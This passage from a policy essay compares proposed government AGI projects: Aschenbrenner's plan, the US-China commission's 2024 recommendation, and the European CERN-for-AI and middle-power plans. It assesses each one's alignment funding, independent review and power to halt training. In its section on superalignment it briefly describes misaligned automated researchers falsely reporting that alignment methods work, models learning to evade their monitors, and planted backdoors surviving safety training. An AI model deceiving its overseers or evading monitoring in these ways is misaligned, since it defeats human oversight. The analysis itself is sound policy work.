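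In the chapter, Aschenbrenner does not specify who in that chain could halt a run, and he remarks that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances should operate. In a footnote he suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president did not know about. Confirmation would not give senators a say in whether a particular training run goes ahead.

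He also wanted allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to take part. He cited as a precedent the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Such a pact would give an ally a veto over using the system, but the veto would come too late if the system were dangerous during training.

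Outside reviewers would have a hard time getting access to the project Aschenbrenner proposed. He expected researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material and less freedom to leave. Neither his chapter on the project nor his chapter on alignment provides for outside review, whereas the MAGIC proposal had at least mentioned an outside auditor.

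### How AI systems would help to align their successors

Aschenbrenner sets out his technical plan in the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*. It starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots useful. The model tries something, people rate the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. If a model wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had just invented, a human rater would not know whether the code contained a hidden security hole, so training could not penalise the model for putting one there.

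People would therefore begin with systems only somewhat more capable than themselves. Aschenbrenner compares this to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, which is difficult but less hopeless than giving the job to a six-year-old. He relies on several lines of research, and expects each to cover only part of the gap:

- **Evaluation.** Judging work is usually easier than producing it. A scientific paper may take months to write and a couple of hours to assess. But this advantage has limits, since GPT-2 or even GPT-3 could not reliably detect bad behaviour by GPT-4.
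- **Scalable oversight.** An AI assistant would direct the human rater to suspicious places, such as one odd line among the million.
- **Generalisation.** Developers would train a model to be honest about things people can check, and study whether it stays honest about things they cannot. Aschenbrenner and colleagues at OpenAI had tested a version of this by having a small model supervise a larger one. The method closed some of the gap between the two, but by no means all of it.
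- **Interpretability.** Researchers would look inside the model for the equivalent of a lie detector, or read the reasoning that it writes out in English before it answers.
- **Adversarial testing.** Researchers would deliberately plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether safety training removed it. In early experiments, some such faults survived.

If these methods produced systems that people could trust, those systems would take over most of the alignment research under human direction, an approach called automated alignment research. Aschenbrenner imagines as many as 100 million automated researchers making a decade's progress in machine learning in about a year. The models at the end of that year might have an entirely new design and no longer reason in words that anyone can read. He doubts that human researchers could align such a model directly.

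The project would then depend on automated researchers whose honesty is in doubt. A misaligned system could report that an alignment method works when it does not, and its human supervisors might be unable to check the result. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem. He also points out that capability research has clear scores to improve, while alignment research has few trusted measures, so automation might speed up capabilities much more than alignment.

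He proposes increasing capability in steps, with strong guarantees for the research and much better measurements at each one. That could work if the first system is trustworthy and each step is small enough for one generation to check the next. He gives the first system a "pretty reasonable shot" at being trustworthy. The second condition is harder to meet, because he also thinks AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it in less than a year.

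The chapter's main provision for alignment is that laboratories should be willing to devote "a large fraction of their compute" to automated alignment research during this period, "if necessary". Later in the chapter, the fraction becomes a large majority. Neither passage sets a minimum, and "if necessary" leaves the decision to people who also want the compute for capability research.

Aschenbrenner is more definite about monitoring, suggesting that a project might need as much compute to monitor its models as to run them. This would roughly double the cost of running them, so anyone with a tight budget would have an ongoing reason to monitor them less closely.

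He also wants extremely high confidence in the alignment methods before each tenfold step towards superintelligence, and thinks approving a new generation should be as serious a decision as launching a military operation. This comes close to demanding a safety case for every step. But researchers would first have to work out what evidence would justify the next step, and he ranks this among the most urgent tasks in the field. At the time, he counted perhaps a few dozen serious researchers working on the whole problem.

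Aschenbrenner expects some alignment failures, so he adds defences meant to keep them from becoming catastrophes. The most capable models would run in an air-gapped data centre, under security that requires many people to sign off. Developers might remove biology and chemistry from the training material, so that a rogue model would be less able to make weapons. For as long as possible, they would avoid training a model by trial and error on distant goals, such as making money over a year, since it might learn to commit fraud. They would also avoid training it against their own monitoring tools, because it might learn to evade them.

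He writes that the project should set these limits in advance and drop them only if absolutely necessary. The plan has no separate body to make that decision, so the same managers who had to win the race would decide whether winning it required dropping a safeguard.

### Spending a lead on safety

A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner treats it as time that a project can use for safety. At a critical moment, the United States might delay for six months to gain more assurance, or move much of its compute from capabilities to alignment.

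If its rival continues at the same speed, a project with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind. Aschenbrenner expects that a country with only a two-month lead would almost certainly not pause. He considers an international safety treaty fanciful because each side would fear that the other might break out of it first, and he sees a healthy lead for the democracies as the main hope, perhaps the only one.

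This is why he treated secrecy as a safety measure. He thought China could make adequate chips, though two to three times worse for their price than Nvidia's, and could probably build power stations faster than the United States. American companies' better training methods might be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in compute, but that lead would disappear if China stole the methods or copied the weights of a finished model. An American pause would then achieve little, because a less careful developer could continue with the same model.

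The plan has a serious internal difficulty. Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of a few months could be militarily decisive, because those months might separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one. If so, every month spent on safety gives up some of the advantage that the government built the project to obtain. A large lead makes a pause possible, but the plan contains no rule requiring one, so a pause would depend on unusual restraint by the head of the project.

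The size of the lead is also uncertain. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* points to collapsing prices and to credible allegations of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If rivals can acquire most of a leading model's abilities so cheaply, concentrating compute in one country gives less of an advantage, and the argument for a race is weaker. On a narrower reading, Aschenbrenner's claim concerned only the very best models, whose owners could still keep their methods private. Even then, a project could plan a long pause only if its rivals could not copy those models quickly.

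Aschenbrenner writes much of *Situational Awareness* in the future tense, so its predictions are easy to mistake for proposals. He calls his main claim descriptive, and in a heading near the end of his chapter on the project, he warns that the project is inevitable but that "whether it's good is not". The table below separates his predictions from his advice.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. | Forecast |
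| The leading laboratories will merge, and Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars. | Forecast |
| Laboratories should be willing to give a large fraction of compute to automated alignment research. | Recommendation, with the condition "if necessary" |
| The project needs extremely high confidence in its alignment methods before each tenfold step. | Recommendation, with no set standard and no named judge |
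| The project may have to delay for about six months at a critical moment. | Possibility that the lead is meant to allow for |
| The Senate should confirm the project's key officials. | Suggestion in a footnote |

None of these is a binding rule, and an essay could not impose one. But Hammond's 2023 plan, also an essay, described three tiers of research that an official could have written into a regulation. Aschenbrenner explains well what could go wrong but leaves the rules to whoever sets up the project. His forecast could therefore come true even if no one follows his advice on alignment.

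### The draft order reported in July 2024

A month later, allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate for president, were drafting an executive order on AI. According to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024), the order would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and require an immediate review of regulations its drafters thought unnecessary. The newspaper did not describe any of these projects as an attempt to build AGI.

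The draft would have created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure them against foreign adversaries. It would thus have kept some kind of evaluation, but put the industry in charge of it. The order it was meant to replace, which Joe Biden signed in 2023, used emergency powers to subject the next generation of AI systems to safety testing.

Review by agencies led by AI companies would be weak, because the reviewers may well owe their appointments and salaries to the companies whose models they judge. The Post did not report what the agencies would test for or whether they could block a release.

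The draft's status was also doubtful. A person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit run by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute's spokeswoman said it did not represent the institute's official position. Trump's campaign responded by linking to an old blog post saying that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his staff.

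### What the commission recommended

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report every year on how trade and economic relations with China affect American national security, and to recommend laws or other action. The commission has twelve members and belongs to the legislative branch, but it cannot pass laws, fund programmes or give orders to agencies. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, therefore overstated Congress's role, since the push came from its advisers.

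The advice still had some weight. On 19 November 2024 the commission sent Congress its annual report, which all twelve members had approved. That year the commission had held six public hearings, one on emerging technologies, and heard 59 expert witnesses. The summary volume, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), contains 32 recommendations, and the AGI programme is the first of the ten marked as most important.

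The commission asked Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, and added that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

A system that equals human ability in every domain would satisfy the first half of this definition, but the second half describes something close to what other writers call superintelligence. If Congress adopted the whole definition, it would be funding a system that nobody in the programme could outperform at any task, including checking the system itself.

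Two actions follow the definition. Under the first, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and associated funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, among others. Congress normally appropriates money one year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to build something large for a single government customer. A multiyear contract lets an agency commit for longer, so the company has more reason to build.

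Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to fill the US government's rated orders before ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders before those with the lower rating. If a chipmaker or a manufacturer of electrical transformers could not serve everyone, it would have to supply the AGI programme before its other customers.

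Together, these powers would create a project like the one Aschenbrenner had forecast, with private companies doing the work under government contracts. The commission did not propose nationalising any company or creating a new laboratory.

### Money and safety in the recommendation

The recommendation, as the commission put it to Congress, provides for funding but does not specify an amount for the programme or any part of it. It does not mention alignment, model evaluation or safety review. It gives no one the authority to halt training or deployment, and assigns no one, inside or outside the programme, to assess whether the system is dangerous.

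One could argue in the commission's defense that its recommendation was not a law, and that it listed the two actions as "among the specific actions" it wanted, so Congress could have added others. Because the commission's mandate concerns economic rivalry with China, it could also reasonably have left the control of AI systems to bodies that know more about them.

Several other recommendations on the same list weaken this defence because they specify oversight in detail. One would require prior approval and continuing oversight of Chinese involvement in American biotechnology companies. Another would set up an office, with its own staff and money, to supervise American investment in countries such as China. A third is for a classified assessment, due within 180 days, of how well US intelligence could detect Chinese preparations for war, followed by a briefing to Congress. The commission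 even proposed a stop authority for consumer goods, under which the Consumer Product Safety Commission could order a recall on its own if it had evidence of a substantial hazard and the Chinese seller did not respond. The AGI recommendation could easily have included a few lines of this kind.

The recommendation sets one standard for the companies' performance, which is to advance the policy at a "pace and scale" that suits the goal of American leadership in AGI. A contracting officer who followed this wording would measure progress by speed and size. A contractor that paused for three months to investigate an alarming result would fall short of the only goal in the text.

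Both powers could still help with alignment if Congress set conditions on their use. A multiyear contract could release each payment only after outside evaluators had approved a safety case, or could require the company to reserve a fifth of its compute for alignment research. Priority ratings could give safety researchers first access to chips. Without such conditions, long contracts might make the project harder to halt. The government usually owes a company compensation if it cancels a multiyear contract early, so an official who wanted to stop would also have to justify that expense.

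### The case for a race, and the evidence for it

The commission's case rests on the advantage of being first. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter that covers AI, argued that the country leading in key technologies, especially those that favour the first mover, would tip the balance of power and gain economically far into the century. It added that Xi Jinping's government had recognised the value of seizing that advantage.

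The commission described the United States and China as "neck and neck" across emerging technologies, with the leader varying by technology, The Decoder reported. In its summary volume, the commission judged that the US led in most of the categories that matter for AI, including computing power, algorithms and data, but warned that China was advancing rapidly and had found some ways around export controls. This shows that China was a strong competitor in AI, but not that its government had decided to build AGI.

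Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters when the report appeared that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who was writing a book on the competition to build superintelligence, searched the 793-page report for evidence of this. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment.

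Lovely then looked at China's public statements. Its 2017 national AI plan aims for a world-leading position by 2030, but expresses that goal largely in industrial terms, with a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI sector. He put that at about $190 billion in today's money, not far above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market in 2030. He thought this looked like ordinary industrial ambition, since some forecasters expect AGI to more than double an economy's size every year. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. Intelligence later showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

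He also found mistakes that made him doubt the report's technical competence. It refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls the company OpenAI a closed model.

One reader of Lovely's article agreed that the question was important but thought parts of his criticism were badly flawed. The reader argued that a 2017 plan shows little about what Chinese leaders privately believed in 2024, because almost everyone's expectations of AI had changed in between, and that errors about product names don't show that AGI is unimportant or far away. Lovely replied that he had also cited more recent material, and that the commission's failure to produce evidence was itself fairly convincing. He thought that someone who knew the products should have read the commission's draft, given that its first recommendation was an arms race.

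Lovely is right that the published report did not establish Helberg's claim. The commissioners may have seen better evidence in secret, since they received classified briefings and their letter to Congress explains that some of what they learned could go into a classified annex. But readers outside the government could not have weighed that evidence, so it is a weak basis for a public call to race.

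The gap in the evidence affects safety as well as foreign policy, because the reason for putting speed ahead of caution is that a rival will otherwise build AGI first. If no rival government is trying to build it, an American programme could take the pauses for which Aschenbrenner wanted a lead. The programme might also persuade China to start its own, a danger that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and separately Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, discussed in 2025.

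The commission's later paper, *Two Loops* (USCC, March 2026), fits Lovely's picture quite well. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about factories. Chinese companies release open models that need less compute to run. Manufacturers deploy them widely, which produces industrial data that competitors elsewhere do not have. This could give China an advantage even if American controls on training chips succeed. If industrial deployment is the main contest, reaching AGI first would not necessarily win it, although a country could pursue both aims.

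### The commission after 2024

The commissioners were still arguing for the programme in February 2025, when Randall Schriver, then vice chair, and Michael Kuiken discussed it in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Axios noted that both parties were eager to outcompete China, while the Trump administration and Congress had little intention of regulating the AI industry. If an AGI programme had no safety terms of its own, general AI law might therefore not supply them.

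In its 2025 report, the commission called for a national quantum computing initiative. Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair when the USCC issued its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, dated 18 November 2026. One of the report's ten chapters covers China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights, and another covers how China collects and uses data.

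One of the commission's 30 recommendations in 2026 calls for independent security assessment of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when they are used in sensitive settings. Such an assessment looks for risks in a finished foreign product, such as a hidden way for an attacker to get in. It does not judge whether a new system might escape its developers' control. But the principle that someone other than the developer should examine a model before people rely on it would also apply to a model built under an American government contract.

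Congress does not have to follow this advice. To create the programme proposed in 2024, it would have to pass a law and appropriate the money, and its committees could add the missing safety terms at either stage. Without such a law, the president can still organise work that agencies already have the authority and money to do. The Genesis Mission, for example, began with an executive order in November 2025.

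## The European plans for a CERN for AI

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, published political guidelines for her next term. In them she promised a European AI Research Council where Europeans could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". This gave the idea of a CERN for AI official backing, but she did not specify whether the council would build AI systems, lend computers to scientists or fund other people's research.

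Supporters have since used the name for at least three projects: a laboratory that would invent trustworthy general-purpose AI, a shared pool of computers for scientists, and an industrial programme to catch up with American companies. Each would need different alignment provisions, but a politician can support all three under that name without promising any. A laboratory needs a protected safety budget and someone with the authority to halt a training run. A computing pool needs rules on what its users may train, and an industrial programme can attach safety conditions to its subsidies.

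### A laboratory that bets on neglected methods

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, worked out the laboratory version in two reports. The first was *CERN for AI* (2024), by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. They wanted the laboratory to have nine features:

- several research routes to trustworthy AI
- enough compute to compete with leading companies
- leaders who could attract scientists and build quickly
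- governance that is both agile and democratic
- security at several levels
- private companies as partners and co-funders
- one hub for staff and between one and five for computers
- partnerships with like-minded countries outside the EU
- a fair division of the benefits among members

Most of these measures would make the laboratory stronger or easier to fund. Safety depends mainly on its research routes, security and governance. The first report leaves the details of governance to the second.

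The European plans treat trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem, so any ambitious attempt at it may well fail. Companies avoid that risk and mostly copy one another, so if their shared approach is unsafe, they will all have the same problem. A public laboratory could run three to ten research programmes on methods that companies neglect. Copying American companies would probably not work anyway, because they have years of confidential know-how and will continue to have better hardware.

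Juijn and colleagues thought it too early to choose the programmes but suggested some candidates. Researchers might combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, as Google DeepMind did in AlphaGeometry 2, to make a system's logic more rigorous. They might also build systems with a mathematical proof that they cannot act outside set limits, an approach to which the British research agency ARIA had given £59 million, or design "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning and so behave more predictably. The last candidate was interpretability, which seems to need a great deal of compute. Anthropic had demonstrated it on a small scale by altering patterns inside its Claude model until the model steered every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge.

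Proofs and interpretability bear directly on alignment, but more rigorous reasoning may not, because it makes a system more useful and capable whether or not the system pursues what its developers intend. The word "trustworthy" covers both cases. Under the EU's ethics guidelines, as the report summarises them, AI is trustworthy only if a diverse group of people shapes it, it is safe, robust and secure, and its provider can be held accountable. A laboratory could make real progress by that standard, for instance by building a medical model that makes fewer errors, and still not know how to control a system more capable than its staff.

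The laboratory could also train large models like those already on the market, to earn money and gain experience with big projects. The proposal includes a warning that the laboratory must not lose sight of its main goal, but no rule to prevent this.

The plans' most specific safety provision is a unit for Risk Assessment, Information sharing and Disclosure (RAID). It would collect outside reports of AI threats, evaluate advanced models and pass its findings to the governments and agencies concerned, but it would have no power to halt anything. It would refer cyberattacks to the EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, and remain responsible for dangers specific to AI, such as deceptive or autonomous behaviour. RAID would be independent of regulators so that companies would not fear punishment for reporting an incident. Because it would sit inside the laboratory, in the high-security section,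 it would be a reasonable outside reviewer of other developers' models, but its reviews of the laboratory's own models would be internal.

Juijn and colleagues borrowed a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Most research would be protected at level 1 or 2, enough to stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals. Models above a risk threshold would be protected at level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, or level 4, which should stop most standard operations by the most capable states. Level 5, which should stop the operations those states care about most, might come later. Interpretability research would mostly stay in the open section, where outside scientists could take part and help review it, but work on the most dangerous models would have to move to the restricted section.

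### Where the €31.5 billion would go

Juijn and colleagues estimated that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over three years. Their central figure is €31.5 billion.

| Item | € billion | Share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 13 | 41% | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | 5 | 16% | Mark-ups of 28% within racks and 15% between them |
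| Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure | 6.5 | 21% | €14 million per megawatt for 470 megawatts |
| Energy | 1.5 | 5% | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Staff | 4.5 | 14% | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Other operations | 1 | 3% | Data-centre maintenance and governance |

Two of the cost estimates do not quite follow from their assumptions. The mark-ups imply closer to €6 billion for connections, and the electricity price implies about €0.9 billion for energy. The differences largely cancel out, so the total is still about right for the hardware described.

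Computing, including its buildings and electricity, takes about €26 billion, or 83% of the budget. There is no budget line for safety. Even if the laboratory's whole purpose is to make AI trustworthy, not all of its spending would necessarily go to safety, because the same chips can run interpretability experiments or train commercial models, and the laboratory's leaders would decide how to divide them among the programmes. The best argument against relying on the leaders' good intentions comes from the report itself, which recounts how OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team and then failed to deliver it because managers considered work on capabilities more urgent.

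The financing could add to that pressure. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, had just over €95 billion for seven years, so the authors thought it unrealistic to fund the institute by reallocating money within the EU budget. They suggested joint borrowing by member states, or a pool of EU, national and company money. If the money were borrowed, they wrote, the EU would have to design the institute to pay for itself. They also expected some companies in the partnership to try to trade trustworthiness for speed, and left it to the leadership to set safeguards.

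If the research failed, the laboratory could recover much of its investment by renting its computers to companies and universities short of computing power. This would make it easier for a director to shut down a dangerous project, because €25 billion of equipment would not sit idle. However, a laboratory with loans to repay might also rent out computers that it could otherwise use for safety research.

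### The 2025 blueprint

In its second report, published about a week after the American data-centre project Stargate was announced in January 2025, the Centre for Future Generations developed the idea into a proposal for an institution. It kept the cost estimate and added that at least 25% of the laboratory's resources, counting both compute and staff spending, should go to "foundational programmes". Without such a commitment, the Centre warned, resources might drift towards quick wins.

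On the 2024 figures, a quarter of the computing and staff budgets would be about €7.6 billion over three years. This is a strong funding provision, since many earlier proposals for a joint laboratory had no fixed share. The 25% minimum has two weaknesses. First, foundational work includes interpretability and systems with provable limits, but also better reasoning and fewer invented facts, which any company would pay for. A director could meet the minimum almost entirely with the latter kind of work. Second, the laboratory has four areas of work (foundational research, scaling up promising methods, applications and hardware), so 25% only gives foundational research an equal share. The hardware programmes could also contribute to safety, for example through tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use AI chips.

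The blueprint would use Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to set up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, a type of body that the EU uses for research partnerships with industry. The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation that the think tank commissioned, compared six models, including the treaty behind the original CERN. It preferred a joint undertaking because such a body can take public and private money, admit countries outside the EU and start quickly. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed, whereas a treaty like CERN's would take years. But a joint undertaking may struggle to hire enough staff. The planned laboratory would need 3,000, and the EU's auditors found that EuroHPC had reached only 36, partly because it could not recruit enough specialists.

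The founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Under the proposed rules, a member could lose its vote or be expelled, for example for passing on technology without permission. Changes to operations or membership policy might need a supermajority among all full members and another among the founders, so that newcomers could not vote to abandon the original mission.

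The Centre for Future Generations adapted its research model from DARPA, the American defence research agency. A programme director would defend a bold idea before a panel of experts for three months. If the panel accepted it, the director would have great freedom to hire and spend over five to seven years. Only about one programme in ten would have to succeed. Most programmes would work through universities and companies across Europe, but those that have dangerous uses or train large models would employ teams inside the laboratory.

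This suits a search for new alignment methods, since nobody knows which will work and a director can drop a failed project cheaply. It suits large training runs less well, because a failure rate of nine in ten is acceptable only when failure just wastes money. The three-month test comes before anyone has seen what the system can do, which makes later checks especially important.

### Release rules and the power to stop

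The blueprint has three stages for releasing models, each more restrictive than the last. At first, the laboratory would publish its models for anyone to use and adapt. Once models posed too great a risk in areas such as cyberattacks or synthetic biology, it would license the weights only to vetted companies. For models that raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and let customers use them through its own servers.

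That sequence makes sense against theft and misuse, because the laboratory can withdraw a service but not a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It does less for alignment. Even in the strictest stage, the model is running and has paying customers, and keeping it on the developers' servers doesn't remove the danger that it might act against them. This stage was also expected to earn more than the research programmes cost, so the laboratory would have its strongest financial reason to deploy a model when the model was most dangerous.

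Four bodies would share control:

- The Member Representative Board would consist of one political representative from each country, with votes partly weighted by investment. It would appoint and could replace the executive director, and would approve major decisions to scale up or release a model.
- The executive director would have the final say over internal decisions and appoint the other directors.
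- The Mission Alignment Board would carry out audits that managers could not influence, and publish parts of them. ("Alignment" here means keeping the institution to its purpose.)
- The Scaling and Deployment Board, made up of independent experts, would advise the Member Representative Board and the laboratory's executives on larger models and their release.

The experts and the directors would together write a Safety and Security Framework, modelled on the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would set capability thresholds and the protections the laboratory must have in place when a model crosses them. For instance, a model with a certain level of skill in synthetic biology might need closer monitoring and better defences against theft. A separate Responsible Governance Plan would set out in advance when the institution itself must add new checks. The Centre for Future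 Generations reasoned that managers would otherwise have to invent those checks under great pressure.

This amounts to a substantive mandate for safety work, though the thresholds were still to be written. The blueprint does not explicitly require a safety case before a training run, but a framework could, and the experts could demand one when the board's approval is needed.

The blueprint is less clear about who could stop a run, and it gives nobody explicit power to halt one that has begun. The member countries could veto scaling and release by refusing to approve the next major step. Between those decisions, they would receive quarterly reports and stay out of daily operations. If a model showed alarming behaviour the week after a report, only the executive director could act at once. The board could dismiss a director who refused to act, but it would first have to find out. The blueprint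 makes that somewhat more likely by protecting whistleblowers and warning that hiding information without a security reason could end a programme.

The plan provides for independent review better than most proposals do. Its two expert boards would answer to the member countries, not to the managers, and it calls for public safety assessments that cover models still in training. But the Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety framework, share responsibility for enforcing it every day and audit how well it works, so it would be evaluating its own work. The Mission Alignment Board could easily take over the audit. A harder problem is that every reviewer would ultimately answer to governments that had invested €30 billion or more and wanted a return.

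### What the Commission has created

The Commission has so far split the idea into a science programme and a building programme. In November 2025 it launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a pilot with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates funding, data, computing time and talent without a central laboratory. The Commission tasked it with helping scientists in every field use AI and supporting basic research on AI itself, notably on safe and secure frontier systems.

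Safety is part of RAISE's mandate, but the pilot's budget is about a third of 1% of what Juijn and colleagues asked for. Even if RAISE spent all of it on safety, that would be less than 2.5% of the proposed laboratory's staff budget, which doesn't include chips. The pilot is a useful grant programme for researchers who already have ideas, but it could not test an alignment method on the largest models.

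At a summit in Paris in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund to build four AI gigafactories with private investors. Each would be a data centre with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. She called the public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". Its stated aim is to let all European scientists and companies, not only the biggest, develop very large models. In April 2025 the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan raised the planned number of gigafactories to as many as five.

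If Europe builds all five gigafactories, they will hold about 500,000 chips. Each of the 200,000 superchips in the 2024 plan contains two AI chips, so the proposed laboratory would have had 400,000. The gigafactories could therefore match the hardware the think tank requested, depending on the quality of the chips. But they would not provide the laboratory's common research programme, the quarter of its compute reserved for foundations, or the board that must approve the next large model. Data centre operators provide computing time, and the safety of the resulting systems depends mostly on the customers.

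Critics had made a similar complaint about the AI factories, a smaller EU programme that upgrades public supercomputers. The Centre for Future Generations calculated that the programme's limit of €400 million per site would pay for only about 5,000 superchips. It also objected that the programme had no targeted research strategy and no governance designed for increasingly capable and autonomous systems. The gigafactories largely address the complaint about scale. But more chips don't provide a research strategy or suitable governance, and the lack of suitable governance becomes more serious as training runs grow.

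Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, criticizes EU institutions in general more harshly. He accuses them of announcing lofty ambitions and then reducing them to badly underfunded subsidies for speculative research, which would produce results only after the Americans had deployed superintelligence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise warns that scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change much, since five American companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026.

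The criticism is fair if the programmes are judged by von der Leyen's comparison with CERN. CERN concentrates its main experiments in one place and, according to Juijn and colleagues, employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. The criticism is less fair if each programme is judged by what the Commission set out to do. RAISE is for scientists who need AI, and a central laboratory might have drawn money away from them. The gigafactories are for companies that need computing power. Neither aim requires the EU to direct the development of AGI.

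A European project would be subject to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model. No American proposal of 2024 included a comparable outside authority. But the Act mainly covers models that developers place on the market, so it is a weak tool for halting a training run inside a laboratory. It would also be awkward for the Commission to enforce the law against an institute that it had founded, paid for and might help to govern.

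### A frontier project for middle powers

By 2026 some Europeans had concluded that Europe could not manage alone. The European Council on Foreign Relations, in *Capability club*, proposed that the EU lead a club of "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share the cost of advanced AI and look for alternatives to current methods, because each member's budget is probably too small to catch up with the United States or China. Like the 2024 report, the proposal depends on a new method making up for a shortage of money.

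Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers that bet insufficient. He wrote *The Moonshot* just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model. He argues that the Americans cut off their allies without seriously considering them. If the best models bring decisive economic and military power, and the United States is that unpredictable, he reasons, a country that wants to be sure of its position needs its own frontier model. Leicht doubts both premises and would still rather allies bargained for access. He invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan would never work.

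The coalition would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. It would found something like a private company, run by about seven exceptional founders and organised like the most successful American developers. Leicht estimates the cost at $500 billion over four years, and admits that his figures for chips and data centres may be off by a lot:

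- $275–300 billion for some 3 million chips and the data centres to hold them
- $65 billion for staff
- $25 billion to buy existing AI companies such as Mistral
- $25 billion for rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones are ready
- $13 billion for energy and improvements to the grid

This is well over ten times the price of the laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposed less than two years earlier. Part of the difference comes from hardware, since Leicht wants more than seven times as many chips, and part comes from pay. Both plans have a staff of about 3,000, but the earlier one budgeted €500,000 a year for each person, while Leicht allows more than $3 million for each member of the technical corps. American companies pay in shares that may become very valuable, and the project would have to match that in cash.

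The lines above total between $403 billion and $428 billion. They cover chips, buildings, people, companies and power, but don't show how the company would divide its researchers or compute between alignment and capabilities. A reserve for alignment could come from those sums or from the remainder.

In Leicht's design, the company should respond to governments on matters including safety, public policy and national security. Each country would appoint a "project czar" of ministerial rank with a team of experts, modelled on the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. The czars would tell the company when it touched on a non-negotiable demand, and their governments when they were hindering the company. Such a team could notice a safety problem and report it to a minister quickly. But the czars are meant to be convinced supporters of the project, which makes them more liaison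 officers than independent reviewers. Leicht also keeps them entirely out of technical operations so that bureaucracy does not slow the work.

Juijn and colleagues wanted a European laboratory because they thought the usual way of building frontier models was inherently unsafe. Leicht would copy that method because it is the only known way to reach the frontier, and he would hire former employees of the American companies partly for the techniques they bring. His project would therefore begin with roughly those companies' alignment methods, including any flaws. He considers the new approaches on which the 2024 report relied long shots, though fine as part of a broad portfolio. If he is right, a laboratory that waits for a safer method may never matter, but his own project would add another developer using an unsafe method if Juijn and colleagues are right about the usual approach.

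Leicht's defences against American pressure could also make the project harder to stop for safety reasons. He fears that the United States would tempt members to leave, so he wants them to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, with no way to take it back. A member that left because it had become frightened of the system would lose its investment, just like one that had accepted a better offer from Washington. An exception for safety, which an outside panel could confirm, might separate the two cases, but a government that wanted to leave for money would also have a strong incentive to claim it.

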